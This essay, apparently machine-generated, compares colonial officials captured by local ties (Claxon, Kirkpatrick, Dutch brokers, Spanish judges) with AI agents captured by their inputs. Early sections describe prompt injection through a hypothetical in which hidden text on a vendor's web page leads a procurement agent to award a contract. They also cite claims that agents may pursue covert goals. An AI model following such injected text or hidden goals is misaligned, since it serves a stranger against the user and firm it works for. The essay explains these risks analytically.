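# Colonial officials who went native and AI agents captured by their inputs

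## What do "going native" and capture by inputs mean?

"Going native" is a colonial-era phrase for a European official taking up the ways or loyalties of the place where he served. Some of these officials came to work for local relatives, business partners or rulers, against the orders of the company or crown that paid them. AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task over many steps by reading material and using tools, have a related problem. They can be captured by their inputs, which means that something they read, or someone they deal with, turns them against the user or firm they work for.

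Robert Claxon was an early English case of going native. He converted to Islam and drew an allowance at a sultan's court in the Deccan, in south-central India, then came to the East India Company's merchants at Surat, apparently penitent. They trusted him with more than forty pounds to buy goods, and he took the money back to the Deccan. The historian Sumit Guha retells the episode on the site Not Even Past, drawing on the 1613 account of Nicholas Withington, an annoyed Company merchant. Withington counted four English "renegadoes" in the Deccan, besides many Portuguese.

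Suppose a firm asks an AI agent to compare suppliers and order from the best. One vendor's web page, which nobody at the firm has read, contains a passage written for software rather than for human customers. The agent treats that passage as part of its instructions and gives the vendor the contract.

### Principals, capture and adaptation

Economists call the party that delegates a task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent. In their classic 1976 definition, Michael Jensen and William Meckling described this relationship as a contract under which the principal engages the agent to perform a service and gives up some authority to decide. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the costs they identified. The principal spends money on monitoring, the agent spends effort on giving assurances, and a "residual loss" remains because the agent's decisions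 still differ from those the principal would have made.

Lawyers define "agent" more narrowly than economists do. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an authoritative summary of the American rules, which requires that both sides consent and that the agent act under the principal's control. Under the Restatement, a computer program cannot at present be an agent in law. AI agents are still agents in the economists' sense, whatever courts decide later. Their principals are the users and firms they act for, just as the colonial officials' principals were the directors in London or the crown in Madrid.

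Local capture means that an official or AI agent acts for a party met at the place of work, against the principal's instructions or interests. It differs from plain cheating because it involves a third party. A clerk who overpays for silk and pockets the difference has robbed his employer. If he overpays because the weaver's agent is his father-in-law, he is serving someone else's interest at the Company's expense. Real cases mix the two, and it is far from clear that Claxon's forty pounds benefited the sultan.

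Adaptation means taking on local language, habits or knowledge without acting against the principal, and unlike capture it is harmless. Trading companies needed a good deal of it, and so does anyone who wants an AI agent to follow the conventions of an unfamiliar project. From a distance, adaptation can be hard to tell from capture, as it was with James Kirkpatrick, the East India Company's Resident, or political representative, at Hyderabad around 1800, who married a noblewoman of the city. The two can also be hard to distinguish when the principal's instructions conflict with its interests. The useful test is whom the act serves, so an official who ignores an out-of-date order because obeying it would ruin his employer has disobeyed but has not been captured.

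An agent can also fail its user because of the firm that runs it. A shopping agent, for example, might pass over the cheapest offer because the firm has a deal with a more expensive seller. The agent is then serving one principal, the firm, at the expense of another, the user, but no outside party it dealt with during the task has captured it.

### The distant officials and their post

The English East India Company, founded in 1600, was still purely a trading company in the mid-eighteenth century, with posts at Calcutta, Madras and Bombay. After 1757 it ruled large parts of India, and by 1815 it had the most powerful army there. Its employees, who had been buyers and bookkeepers, became tax collectors, judges and diplomats. The Dutch had a similar company. The Spanish crown appointed judges to its American *audiencias*, which were both high courts and governing councils. These judges also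 supervised lower officials.

One official estimate from the age of sail was that a letter from Britain to India took 180 days on average. Qatar Digital Library's *London to Basra in Twenty-Two Days* gives a shorter figure of 117 days for the sea passage from London to Bombay. The two figures are compatible because Bombay was nearer than Bengal and a letter also had to wait for a ship. In 1812, 57 ships left England for the East, but they sailed in convoys, so a director had ten chances that year to send a letter. Only one ship sailed between mid-July and late December.

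Getting an answer took much longer. A group of ships left Portsmouth on 10 March 1812, called at Madras and then Bengal, and returned to the Thames on 16 May 1813, so even when nothing went wrong, a reply took a little over fourteen months. Distance inside India added to the delay. A letter written near Delhi in April 1806 took about five months to reach Calcutta and arrived in London the following April. Urgent news could travel faster overland. Word of the peace of 1814 got from London to Basra, at the head of the Persian Gulf, in 22 days, but that was exceptional. Governor-General Wellesley complained in 1800 that he had gone nearly seven months without any word from England.

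By the time an order arrived, the war, price or alliance it dealt with might have changed, so the directors had little choice but to let men in Bengal make purchases, loans and even treaties on their own judgement. That freedom also let an official serve somebody else for a year or more before London could object.

### What an AI agent consists of

An AI agent also gets wide discretion, even though its principal may be seconds away. Colonial officials had discretion because letters were slow, whereas an AI agent has it because it works fast and a user who has to approve every step might as well do the task. Kolt gives the example of AutoGPT, an early agent from 2023 that needed the user's consent for certain actions, a requirement its developers planned to relax as the project went on. He also cites the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about machines that act so fast that people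 lack the information to step in before the action is complete.

An AI agent is built around a model, a program whose general behaviour comes from training on very large amounts of text. The deploying firm and the user supply instructions, which go into the context window. This window holds all the text the model can take into account at one time. The model then produces either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as a search engine, a company database or a payment service. Other software runs the tool and adds the result to the context window, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. Some agents also have persistent memory, which consists of notes or files they save in one session and read in later ones.

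The model receives its principal's orders and a stranger's web page as text in the same context window. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an agent follows instructions that someone with no authority over it has put in the text it reads. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper on delegation to AI, makes the related point that an AI agent does not stay fixed after delegation. A firm that tests the model and its own instructions beforehand still cannot test the pages the agent will open later.

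Papers disagree about whether such an agent has interests of its own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says flatly that it does not, which removes the usual cause of agency problems, an employee who would rather have leisure or perks. In that account, problems can still arise because the principal cannot write down everything it wants and because the agent takes in sources the principal never sees, such as a vendor's page. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says more cautiously that most present agents "arguably" have no hidden agenda. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) leans the other way and cites evidence that training itself can give an AI agent goals that it then pursues covertly.

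Local capture does not depend on who is right. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) explains why by noting that, in economic theory, conflicting interests are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem. If both sides know the same things, the principal can in theory write a contract that makes even an unwilling agent behave, but if they do not, even an agent with exactly the principal's aims may do what the principal would have forbidden. Economists distinguish hidden information, which the agent holds before taking the job, from hidden action, which the principal cannot observe afterwards. The merchants at Surat faced both, since they could not tell whether Claxon's penitence was real or see what he did with the money after he left.

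### A loaded phrase

The phrase "going native" implies that European life is the standard and that a man sinks when he takes up local life. This is a racial judgement. The phrase is also a poor description because it covers both adaptation and capture. An officer who wore Indian dress at home and one who passed his employer's secrets to a neighbouring court could both be described this way.

The Company's fear of local attachment went together with discrimination by descent. According to Not Even Past, the Company forbade the children of "native women" to travel to England in 1786, after it found that one Indian-born young man had gone there and become an army cadet. The rule restricted people because of their parentage, regardless of their service to the Company.

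An official could also be loyal to his imperial employer without acting well. A perfectly loyal Company servant in the 1790s helped to tax and police a conquered population. A captured one might soften a demand on the court where he had friends, or lend the Company's soldiers to a business partner with debts to collect, so his capture could leave local people better or worse off. Likewise, an AI agent that faithfully serves a swindler is loyal in the sense used here. Kolt wants AI agents to be loyal to social interests beyond those of their direct users, which is a different and more demanding standard.

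### Speed, visibility and reversibility

Three measures can be used to compare the two kinds of capture. The first is speed, which is the time, or the number of exposures, from first contact to the first act against the principal. An exposure is one encounter with the source of influence, such as a dinner, a loan or a web page. Counting exposures as well as days matters because an AI agent can read a hundred documents while an official waits for an audience.

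Visibility covers the detection delay, which is the time between the first act against the principal and the principal's learning of it, and the share of cases that anyone ever finds. The share is harder to measure because nobody can count the undiscovered cases. Historians know about Claxon because Withington was annoyed enough to write about him. A principal also sees only what reaches it. The directors had letters and ledgers, some of them written by the man in question. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, the principal likewise sees an AI agent through recorded traces, without direct access to its internal condition.

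Reversibility should be split into recovering the agent, undoing its acts and closing the channel of influence, because these can have quite different outcomes. Claxon seemed to have come back to the Company but had not, the forty pounds were gone, and the Deccan court went on offering Englishmen a living. With an AI agent, a fresh session may restore good behaviour at once, but it doesn't reverse the payment the agent sent or remove the vendor's page, which the next agent can still read.

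### What economic theory can say

Agency theory links the two subjects, and scholars have applied it to each. In *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company*, Hejeebu (2005) studied servants who traded both for the Company and for themselves. She concluded that private trade, carried on with the help of Company resources, and the threat of dismissal made their contracts work, while salaries and the bonds they posted before employment did little.

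Kolt applies the theory to AI agents and finds that the old problems carry over better than the old remedies. The problems are unequal information, the scope of the agent's authority, its loyalty, and its power to pass work on to other agents. Rewards may not change how an AI agent goes about a task, human monitors may not keep up with its speed and scale, and it is unclear how anyone would impose a fine or social disgrace on it. Kolt argues from the structure of the problem and offers no measurements, but Hejeebu's result gives the argument some support, because profitable private trade and dismissal both work on a man with something to lose.

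It is also unclear how far economic models apply to AI. The economist Robin Hanson used them to argue against fears of catastrophic losses from AI agents. In these models, agency rents, the gains an agent can keep for itself at the principal's expense, are usually modest. Stuart Armstrong replied, in *And the AI would have got away with it too if*, that the rents are modest only where institutions or rivals stop agents from abusing their power.

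The models can still indicate what tends to raise rents: private information, complicated tasks, noisy measures of performance and weak competition among agents. They give no general figure for AI because small changes in their assumptions can change the result. They also very rarely include a principal less capable than its agent. Their most serious limitation here is that nearly all of them assume the principal knows every action open to the agent. The firm in the supplier example did not know that its agent could take orders from a web page, and a model that starts with a complete list of the agent's possible actions excludes this problem by assumption.

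No published study appears to compare the capture of colonial officials with the capture of AI agents, so the comparison has to draw on two separate literatures. Historians rely on whatever letters and accounts survived, while much of what researchers know about AI agents comes from attacks they staged themselves.

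## How were colonial officials drawn into local marriages, trade and alliances?

Most officials depended on local people before anyone tried to win the officials over. A new arrival in Bengal had little money, spoke none of the languages used in business or government, and would not see his family for years. The local people who could lend him money, translate for him or share his house had their own interests.

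### Credit and brokers

In mid-eighteenth-century Bengal, a writer, the lowest grade of clerk in the English East India Company, earned a basic salary of about £5 a year. Most Company servants hoped to make their fortunes through private trade within Asia, which the Company allowed, but a clerk on that salary had no capital. He therefore turned to a banian, an Indian merchant who acted as his broker, interpreter and steward and often lent him money. In return, the banian could use the Englishman's name to get goods past a customs post or win official business. Krishna Kanta Nandy, whom the English called Cantoo Baboo, was banian to Warren Hastings. After Hastings became governor of Bengal in 1772, Nandy obtained large contracts to collect land revenue, which Edmund Burke later made part of his case for impeaching Hastings.

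The Dutch company was stricter about private trade, so its officials also needed to trade in other people's names. Sur (2018), in *Individual Interests Behind the Institutional Façade*, reconstructs the case of Jan Pit, who ran the Dutch trading post at Kasimbazar in Bengal. In 1684 the company's seventeen directors appointed Hendrik van Reede to investigate corruption at its posts in India and Ceylon, especially in Bengal. By 1686 his committee had accused Pit of evading tolls, embezzling company funds and running a "small company" for illegal trade. Pit and his colleagues had allegedly traded in the names of three Indian brokers, Deepchand, Kalyan Das and Jai Biswas, and paid them a commission.

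Biswas seems to have gained influence as well as a commission. A rival broker named Jadu testified that Pit had made Biswas the most important broker at the post, and that Biswas had then persuaded the company to dismiss Jadu for fraud. An earlier commissioner, Isaac Soolmans, had warned the director of Bengal not to trust Biswas. The director, a friend of Pit's, replied that Jadu was in the same party as Biswas and no friend of the company. If Jadu told the truth, Biswas used Pit's authority to get rid of a competitor. That would be local capture, although Pit was plainly enriching himself too.

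Jadu's testimony is open to doubt, because he had lost his job to Biswas and Van Reede rewarded him with work supervising the quality of textiles. The committee also had extracts from Kalyan Das's account books, which should be better evidence than a rival's word, but Jadu had translated them. Van Reede had his own motives too. Sur traced the friends and relatives of the men Van Reede accused and found that they all had ties to his political enemies, the Van Goens family. The charges may still be true, but they are a poor guide to how many officials behaved this way, because Van Reede seems to have looked mainly among his opponents.

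### Secretaries who knew the court

A Resident at an Indian court had to write formal letters in Persian, follow the etiquette of audiences and find out what the ruler's ministers were planning. He relied on a munshi, an Indian secretary trained in courtly correspondence, for all of this. *Weak Ties in a Tangled Web* (Wilkinson, 2019) examines the relationships between Residents and munshis from 1798 to 1818. When Mountstuart Elphinstone arrived at Nagpur at the start of 1804, for example, a munshi arranged his first meeting with the raja.

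Munshis were useful because they had friends the Resident did not. Before the Company's last war with Tipu Sultan of Mysore, in 1799, the munshi of William Palmer, Resident at Poona, warned him that two Maratha powers, the Peshwa and Sindhia, were reportedly planning to attack the Nizam of Hyderabad and ally with Tipu. The munshi had heard this from a friend in the service of a rival power. Palmer could hardly object to the friendship, but the friend could also have carried news back to that power, and Palmer would have had difficulty finding out.

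Residents depended more on intermediaries who served them for many years. Ali Naqi Khan worked for John Baillie, later Resident at Lucknow, for thirty years, and Cursetji Sait served at Poona for as long. A Resident had to decide how much to delegate to such a man while still appearing to be in charge. The Company worried about this, and by 1810 it had dismissed one intermediary, whom its records call Syud Ruzzee Khan, for corrupt practices.

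There is more evidence that munshis were suspected than that they turned Residents against the Company. British officials had reason to blame an Indian subordinate when business went wrong, and Wilkinson concludes that the munshis bore most of the risk of the arrangement. Munshis also met resentment at court because, to the ruler's side, they were the ones who had gone to work for foreigners.

### Marriage and cohabitation

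An official could dismiss a munshi or change his banian more easily than he could leave a household. A wife or companion brought relatives who might ask for jobs, contracts or protection. Children gave him a reason to care what happened there after he left, and their hold on any house or land he gave them depended on local goodwill.

Job Charnock, who founded the English settlement at Calcutta in 1690, lived for many years with an Indian woman. Their three daughters married Englishmen connected with the Company, and one son-in-law, Charles Eyre, later ran the settlement. Veevers (2015), in *The Early Modern Colonial State in Asia*, counts the Charnocks among the family networks that laid the foundations of Company government in Bengal. Charnock's local family became part of the Company's own chain of command instead of drawing him away from it, which made the family much harder to see as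 an outside influence.

Around Hudson Bay, marrying an Indigenous woman could help a fur trader's business. Sylvia Van Kirk's *Many Tender Ties* (1980) is one of the standard histories of these unions. Couples married "according to the custom of the country", without a priest but with the consent of the woman's family, who usually received a gift. The women netted snowshoes, made moccasins, prepared furs and interpreted, and their relatives became customers. The directors of the Hudson's Bay Company in London tried for a long time to keep women out of the posts, but their officers largely ignored these efforts. In 1802 the officers at York Factory, on the western shore of the bay, told London that the women did so much necessary work that they were virtually the Company's servants.

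William Connolly worked for the North West Company, a rival of the Hudson's Bay Company until the two merged in 1821. In 1803 he married Suzanne, a Cree woman, by Cree custom. They lived together for nearly thirty years and had several children. He then left her and married Julia Woolrich in Montreal in 1832. After William and Suzanne died, one of their children sued Julia for a share of the estate, and in 1867 a Quebec court ruled that the Cree marriage had been valid.

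A trader like Connolly took on a kinsman's obligations when he married. His wife's family expected generous terms, and food from the post in a bad winter, while his employers wanted furs at a low price. He could satisfy both much of the time, because a trader with no Indigenous relatives would have bought fewer furs. Such a marriage was adaptation until the trader began to favour his relatives at the company's expense, and the same marriage could involve both adaptation and favouritism within a year.

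### Titles, gifts and quarrels at court

Rulers gave European officials titles, robes of honour and sometimes land. In Mughal political culture, a robe or title normally marked the recipient as being in the giver's service. Many officials treated these honours as courtesies, but it was harder to see the income from land that way.

Robert Clive received the most famous of these gifts. After his victory at Plassey in 1757, the Company installed Mir Jafar as nawab, or ruler, of Bengal. In 1759 Mir Jafar granted Clive a *jagir*, a right to land revenue, worth about £27,000 a year. This revenue was the rent the Company owed the nawab for land around Calcutta, so the Company now had to pay its rent to Clive, its own employee. The directors stopped the payments in 1763, and Clive fought the decision. Veevers describes how Clive used his relatives to gain control over the court of directors in London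 and bend its policy to his own interests.

The grant gave Clive a large personal stake in a dispute between the Company and a local ruler over what they owed each other, without anyone having to ask him for a favour in return. It would still be odd to call him the nawab's man, since the nawab owed him the throne.

Officials also looked for local allies in their quarrels with one another. In 1672 Constantijn Ranst, the Dutch director of Bengal, interrogated the widow of Bolleram, a senior Indian employee of the company, and she died. Two of his colleagues, Jacob Verburg and Herman Fentzel, said they had seen him hang her by her bound hands for an hour. Ranst's side produced a relative who said she had died from opium, taken out of shame at the interrogation, and a junior physician who reported traces of poison.

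In Sur's account, Mughal officials then backed both groups of Dutchmen. Shaista Khan, the governor of Bengal, and Malik Qasim, the commander at Hooghly, supported the accusation and added their own complaints about unpaid customs. Ranst replied that Shaista Khan was protecting his private trade, and other Mughal officials, who may have wanted Malik Qasim's job, helped him draft a complaint to the emperor. The directors in the Dutch Republic decided that Ranst was innocent, paid the money demanded and sent an envoy to the emperor to get it back. They later removed Ranst from his post after separate charges of illegal trade and financial mismanagement were proven.

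This dispute was between two alliances in Bengal, each with Dutch and Mughal members, though from the Netherlands it must have looked like a dispute between the company and the Mughals. An official who needed a governor's support against a colleague had a reason to keep that governor happy, whatever the company's orders were.

Residents got into similar trouble more than a century later. *The Residents of the British East India Company at Indian royal courts*, Wilkinson's doctoral thesis, uses the papers of the dozen Residents at major courts to describe how they were drawn into the feuds of royal families. Their personal and public interests blurred, and distance made the Company's officials suspicious of one another. Distance produced rumours as well as opportunities for misconduct, so an accusation against a particular Resident may reflect suspicion rather than anything he did.

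### Families across several ports

The ties described so far belonged to one town or court, but from the later seventeenth century English Company families also spread across Asia. Veevers's *'Inhabitants of the universe'* (2015) argues that their networks, once local and regional, came to cover the whole continent. In the 1710s the merchant John Scattergood corresponded with relatives and associates in Madras, Calcutta, London and Tellicherry, on India's south-west coast, and wrote home from Canton. Some of these correspondents held shares in the same ships.

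An official with a cousin in each port could obtain credit, news and cargo space without asking the Company. If he fell out with the directors, his relatives would still trade with him, so he could manage for longer without the Company's approval. These relatives were often English, and many were Company servants too. Their influence was looser than that of a broker's loan or a father-in-law's request, but they were in effect a second employer with business nearby, while the Company's directors were half a year away.

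Historians disagree about how far these families displaced the directors. Veevers argues that servants pursuing private interests "neglected, resisted or subverted" the Company's public ones, and that real authority moved from London to Asia as a result. He is arguing partly against Philip Stern, who presents Company servants as public officials. Stern's evidence includes a 1697 letter in which Enoch Walsh, a member of the Bombay council, assured London that he had given up all private interest to serve the public. According to Veevers, Walsh was a notorious private trader within three years. Veevers is more convincing here, because servants could be expected to give the directors such assurances, but Walsh's case alone does not show what most servants did.

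Veevers also thinks these disobedient families built the colonial state, which makes their effect on the Company hard to judge. By 1800 the Company had gained much of its territory through men who had pursued their own interests decades earlier, but the shareholders of 1700 had asked for dividends.

### How common were the ties?

The best-known figures on local families come from wills. In *White Mughals* (2002), the historian William Dalrymple reported that Indian wives or companions appeared in about one in three Bengal wills from 1780 to 1785. The share was one in four from 1805 to 1810 and one in six by 1830, and such bequests had almost disappeared by mid-century.

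These are shares of wills, so the share of men who had Indian companions could have been higher or lower. Many men, especially poorer ones, died without a will. Others had already provided for a companion and didn't need to mention her, or preferred not to. The fall over time is large enough that it is probably real, but some of it could reflect growing embarrassment about naming an Indian companion in a legal document. The figures also don't show whether a relationship was a marriage, a less formal arrangement, or the sexual use of a servant or slave.

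In *Gender, Race, and Fortunes in the English East India Company's 'Familial Proto-State'*, MacKillop (2021) used wills that Scots registered at the Company's courts in Bengal, Madras and Bombay between about 1740 and 1820 to study who got their money. He included a will only if it gave clear evidence that the man came from Scotland. Lieutenant William Stuart of the Bengal army, for instance, did not mention being Scottish in his 1800 will, but he named as executor a brother who practised law in Edinburgh. This rule leaves out Scots whose wills held no such evidence, and it may favour men who had kept in touch with home.

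In these wills, children born to local women received far less than relatives in Scotland and usually stayed where they were born. Female relatives at home received considerable sums. Families in Scotland wanted the profits sent back and discouraged new obligations to local women and children. The historian Margot Finn's earlier work on two families, the Munros of Glasgow and the Elliots of Minto, had suggested that social standing could matter as much as colour in how a family treated a mixed-race child. MacKillop found a clear general tendency to keep such children separate.

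Dalrymple's counts show that local families were common among men who left wills in Bengal. MacKillop's evidence suggests that many Scots, at least, still put their families at home first when dividing their fortunes. A man who meant to retire to Perthshire had a reason not to become too attached to the interests of his Indian in-laws. Wills are weak evidence, though, of the favours a man did while in office.

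### Was there a golden age?

*White Mughals* made Kirkpatrick and men like him famous, and gave many readers the impression that Britons and Indians had mixed easily until Victorian racism ended it. The essayist Pankaj Mishra objected that the book generalised from "a few individual cases". In *Assimilation and Transculturation in Eighteenth-Century India*, Dalrymple rejected the idea that men such as Kirkpatrick and David Ochterlony, a Resident at Delhi, were isolated eccentrics.

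The wills support Dalrymple's claim about how many men lived with Indian women, since one in three is too many to dismiss as eccentrics. They are much weaker evidence of assimilation, meaning that the men adopted Mughal manners, made Mughal friends and sometimes converted. A captain could live with an Indian woman for ten years, leave her a small sum and spend every evening with other captains. Mishra's objection is therefore stronger against the claim about culture than against the claim about households.

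The historian Durba Ghosh found in *Sex and the Family in Colonial India* (2006) that most of the women were not nobles, and many were servants or slaves. The men who wrote about them often left out their full names, which makes it hard to know what the women thought of the arrangement. Ghosh also found that the British worried about these relationships from early on, so attitudes did not simply shift from tolerance to prejudice. Some women used wills, pensions and courts to press claims for themselves and their children. MacKillop notes that historians disagree about how much power this gave them.

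Ghosh's point also affects how far marriage could influence officials. A noblewoman with relatives at court could connect an official to powerful people, but if his companion was a servant he could send away without notice, neither she nor her family could easily turn him against the Company. Many of the relationships behind Dalrymple's one in three were probably of the second kind, so the number of households greatly overstates how many officials had influential in-laws.

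### James Kirkpatrick at Hyderabad

Kirkpatrick, a Madras-born officer who spoke Persian and Hindustani, had influential in-laws. In 1798 he succeeded his half-brother William as Resident at the court of the Nizam of Hyderabad. On 1 September that year he concluded a treaty under which the Nizam agreed to dismiss his French-officered troops and pay for Company soldiers instead. The following month Kirkpatrick helped disarm the French-led corps of more than ten thousand men without a battle, which was one of the Company's great diplomatic successes of the decade.

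Around the end of 1798 Kirkpatrick met Khair-un-Nissa, a teenager whose family claimed descent from the Prophet Muhammad and was related to Mir Alam, one of the Nizam's leading officials. Her family had promised her to another man. In Dalrymple's account, the women of her household favoured Kirkpatrick, but her grandfather, Bakar Ali Khan, opposed him. Kirkpatrick converted to Islam, at least formally, and they married, probably late in 1800. Their son was born in March 1801 and their daughter in April 1802.

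By then Hyderabad was full of stories about them. In the worst versions, Kirkpatrick had raped her or had used his position to threaten her family into giving her up. Mir Alam, who had fallen from favour at court, was among those who passed the stories on to British officers. Kirkpatrick made things worse by telling his superiors, and at first even his brother, only part of the truth.

Governor-General Wellesley ordered an inquiry. On 7 November 1801 Lord Clive, the governor of Madras and Robert Clive's son, took evidence in secret from two officers who had served at Hyderabad. They confirmed the relationship but did not support the charge that Kirkpatrick had taken her by force. Wellesley left Kirkpatrick in his post.

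Kirkpatrick remained Resident until he died at Calcutta on 15 October 1805. A few weeks earlier he had sent the two children to England, where his family had them baptised and gave them English names. Their mother, Khair-un-Nissa, died in 1813 without seeing them again. In his will he had left most of his provision to the children, explaining that she had land and jewels of her own. He called the son and daughter his "natural children", the usual term for those born outside marriage, so a count of marriages based on wills alone would miss his marriage to their mother under Muslim law.

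According to some Hyderabad sources that Dalrymple cites, Kirkpatrick became a kind of double agent, working for the Nizam's court against the Company. He had the opportunity, and he had come to dislike Wellesley's bullying of Indian states. He also had a secret that the Nizam's chief minister could have used against him.

The treaty of October 1800 suggests that Kirkpatrick was not secretly working for the Nizam. He was deeply involved with Khair-un-Nissa by then, whereas the 1798 treaty proves little because he negotiated it before he met her. Under the 1800 treaty, the Nizam handed over the districts he had gained from the wars against Mysore to pay for a larger Company force on his own territory. A Resident who was on the Nizam's side might have been expected to get him better terms.

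Kirkpatrick adapted further than almost any other Resident, concealed a relationship that affected his work, and gave several people a hold over him. There is little evidence that he used his office for the Nizam against the Company, and the largest bargain he struck after meeting Khair-un-Nissa favoured the Company. The people at Hyderabad who claimed him as a friend of the Nizam may have been flattering the court, or him. He could still have softened some demands, and any demand he never made would have left no trace in the Company's files.

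## Did local ties make officials serve the home government worse?

Historians know a good deal about Kirkpatrick's marriage but much less about how it affected his work. Wills and account books also cannot show how men with families or brokers in Bengal would have acted without those ties. Comparing officials who married locally with officials who did not would not show whether marriage made the difference, because those who married locally may also have spoken the language better, stayed longer or had poorer prospects at home.

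A proper test needs a measure of conduct across many officials, and local ties that varied for reasons unrelated to the officials' character or where they served. The Spanish crown sold provincial posts in America and recorded the prices, so its records come fairly close to allowing such a test.

### Buying a province

In 1670 Charles II of Spain, who needed money for his wars, decided to sell senior posts in his American empire. The crown had previously sold only minor ones, such as notary posts and seats on town councils. In the *Introduction* to *The Venal Origins of Development in Spanish America*, the political scientist Jenny Guardado (2025) counts more than 2,600 positions sold before the crown stopped in 1751. Most were provincial governorships. The governors, called *corregidores* in Peru and *alcaldes mayores* in Mexico, served five-year terms, during which they collected taxes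 and judged cases.

A bidder sent the crown a sealed letter describing his rank and services and naming a price, which the crown could accept or refuse. He could bid before a post was vacant, because the crown also sold the right to take it over when it next became vacant. Most buyers of governorships were Spaniards living in Spain.

They paid about 4,000 pesos on average for a post with a salary of about 1,000 pesos a year. Historians estimate that a governor could make between 60,000 and 150,000 pesos during his term. He could overtax the province, make people work for him, or force Indigenous villagers to buy goods from him at inflated prices, a practice known as *repartimiento*.

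In *Corruption and the Value of Public Office*, a working paper covering the whole empire, Guardado (2018) treats the price of a governorship as a measure of what buyers expected to make from it. The price alone proves little, since five years' salary came to more than the average price. Changes in the price of the same post are more informative. If bids for a province rise while its salary and mines stay the same, buyers probably expect to get away with more corruption.

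Other research supports this reading of the prices. Garfias and Sellars's *Epidemics, Rent Extraction, and the Value of Holding Office* (2020) found that aspiring officials paid more for posts in districts with a public granary after outbreaks of disease there. Granaries regulated the grain market when food was scarce. An epidemic doesn't make a district more pleasant to live in, but it did give an official with a granary the chance to profit from food prices. Guardado's *Office-Selling, Corruption, and Long-Term Development in Peru* (2018) also found higher prices in provinces where officials could extract more.

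### The judges who supervised the governors

The judges of an *audiencia* could ruin a governor's investment. They had a say in the review he faced at the end of his term, could have him investigated before then, and heard appeals in cases that local people brought against him. The crown had rules to keep these judges apart from local society, including bans on marrying local women and owning property in the district. From 1687 it sold seats on the audiencias as well, along with exemptions from those rules.

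Of the 313 new judges who took office between 1687 and 1751, 138 were creoles, people of Spanish descent born in the Americas. 
Among these creoles, 109 had bought their seats, compared with 13 of the other 175 judges. A judge's birthplace is therefore a good indication of whether he bought his seat, and Guardado used the share of Spanish-born judges on each of the eleven audiencias to measure how well that court supervised governors.

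Comparing prices under different councils could have misled Guardado, because the crown might have sent its best judges to the richest districts, or career judges might have avoided places full of ambitious buyers. She therefore used changes in the councils caused by judges' deaths. Judges normally served for life or until promotion, and 44 of the Spanish-born judges in her data died in office. Creoles replaced some of them, so each death of a Spanish-born judge lowered the Spanish-born share of the council by about 3.8 percentage points on average. She then measured how the price of a post changed from one sale to the next when deaths had changed the council in between.

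Her main estimate uses 1,153 pairs of sales no more than eleven years apart. A rise of one percentage point in the Spanish-born share of a council's judges lowered the price of a governorship by about 1.8%. On a council of ten, replacing one Spanish-born judge with a creole would raise the price of every governorship under it by nearly a fifth. Given the estimate's standard error, the effect could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 3% per point.

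Guardado also checked whether the deaths coincided with something else that could have moved prices, and found no relation to changes in silver output or the timing of sales. The judges' ages predicted their deaths, but their birthplace and education did not.

### How much does the result prove?

The result depends heavily on using judges' deaths in the analysis. When Guardado compared prices directly with the make-up of the councils, she found almost no relationship. She suggests that Madrid's records of who was serving may have been out of date, which would weaken a direct comparison, or that the effect was larger in places where more Spanish-born judges died. Both explanations are plausible, but readers who distrust the method have no simpler comparison that supports the result.

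The number of sales also overstates the evidence, because a judge's death affected every province under his audiencia at once, and there were only eleven audiencias. Guardado reran the analysis with a method that accounts for this and still found a statistically significant effect.

Prices also reflect what buyers expected, which may differ from what governors did. A man bidding from Spain had to know or guess who would supervise him on the other side of the Atlantic. If the post would not fall vacant for years, the council could have changed again by the time he arrived.

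The role of local ties is harder to establish. In the 2018 paper, when a larger share of judges were Spanish-born, fewer judges owned local property, which fits the idea that judges with local interests were lenient. But more judges had a local spouse, so marriage to a local woman cannot explain why prices fell under Spanish-born judges. Some of the effect may have come from competence. Spanish-born judges were less often under age and had more often studied at Spanish universities, and teenage judges with a backlog of cases are a weak threat to a governor even if none of them has relatives in trade.

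Guardado's later work puts more weight on collusion. In her chapter *Captured Administration* (2025), she attributes the rise in prices partly to judges with strong local connections, who stood to gain most from working with the governors. *Venality in a Hierarchical Bureaucracy*, her summary of a 2022 article on Peru, describes judges who went into business with governors despite a ban and then judged complaints about that business. Prices in Peru rose more in provinces known for side income from taxes, forced sales, mining or trade. This pattern fits collusion better than incompetence, though governors with a lot to hide would also gain most from careless judges.

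In the 2018 draft, the text reports the strongest effect in audiencias that faced little military threat, where the crown was less selective about its judges, but the table's column labels place it in threatened audiencias. The 2025 chapter matches the text, so the labels are probably wrong.

The local ties in this research belonged mainly to the judges who supervised the governors. Most governors came from Spain, and the research does not measure whether they had relatives in their provinces. Merchants lent the governors money and supplied the goods for forced sales. Manuel de Amat, an eighteenth-century viceroy of Peru, wrote that judges made large profits through their closeness to those merchants. A judge who protected a merchant's investment at the expense of the crown's rules is a reasonable example of local capture, but the governor he protected may just have been robbing the province.

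### Rebellions and the crown's own share of the blame

For Peru, Guardado found that uprisings were much more likely in periods when judges who had bought their seats dominated the audiencia. Her book extends the argument to Mexico and Bolivia, where eighteenth-century uprisings were more likely in places with a history of governors buying their posts. This history also worsened the food crises that drought and other harsh weather caused in many provinces. Her summaries don't report the size of these effects. Because uprisings are actual events, they partly answer the objection that prices reflect only what buyers hoped for.

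The crown was partly responsible for this. It could not easily dismiss a bad governor who had paid for his post, because it would have had to refund him. Lax supervision even raised the price of a post, since buyers paid more for a province where nobody would check on them. The people of the province and the local treasury bore the cost of putting down a revolt. By the 1770s, however, royal inspectors feared that corruption was endangering Spain's hold on its colonies. Whether the captured judges served the crown badly depends partly on whether one counts its need for cash that year or its interest in keeping the empire.

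### The case for private networks

Veevers takes almost the opposite view of the English company. In *'Inhabitants of the universe'*, he argues that its servants' families built the colonial state, and that they could do so because they were able to work across Asia's social, commercial and political borders. He dates the state's formation to the later seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries, when the Company held only scattered coastal settlements. Earlier historians had dated it to the later eighteenth century, when the Company was conquering territory.

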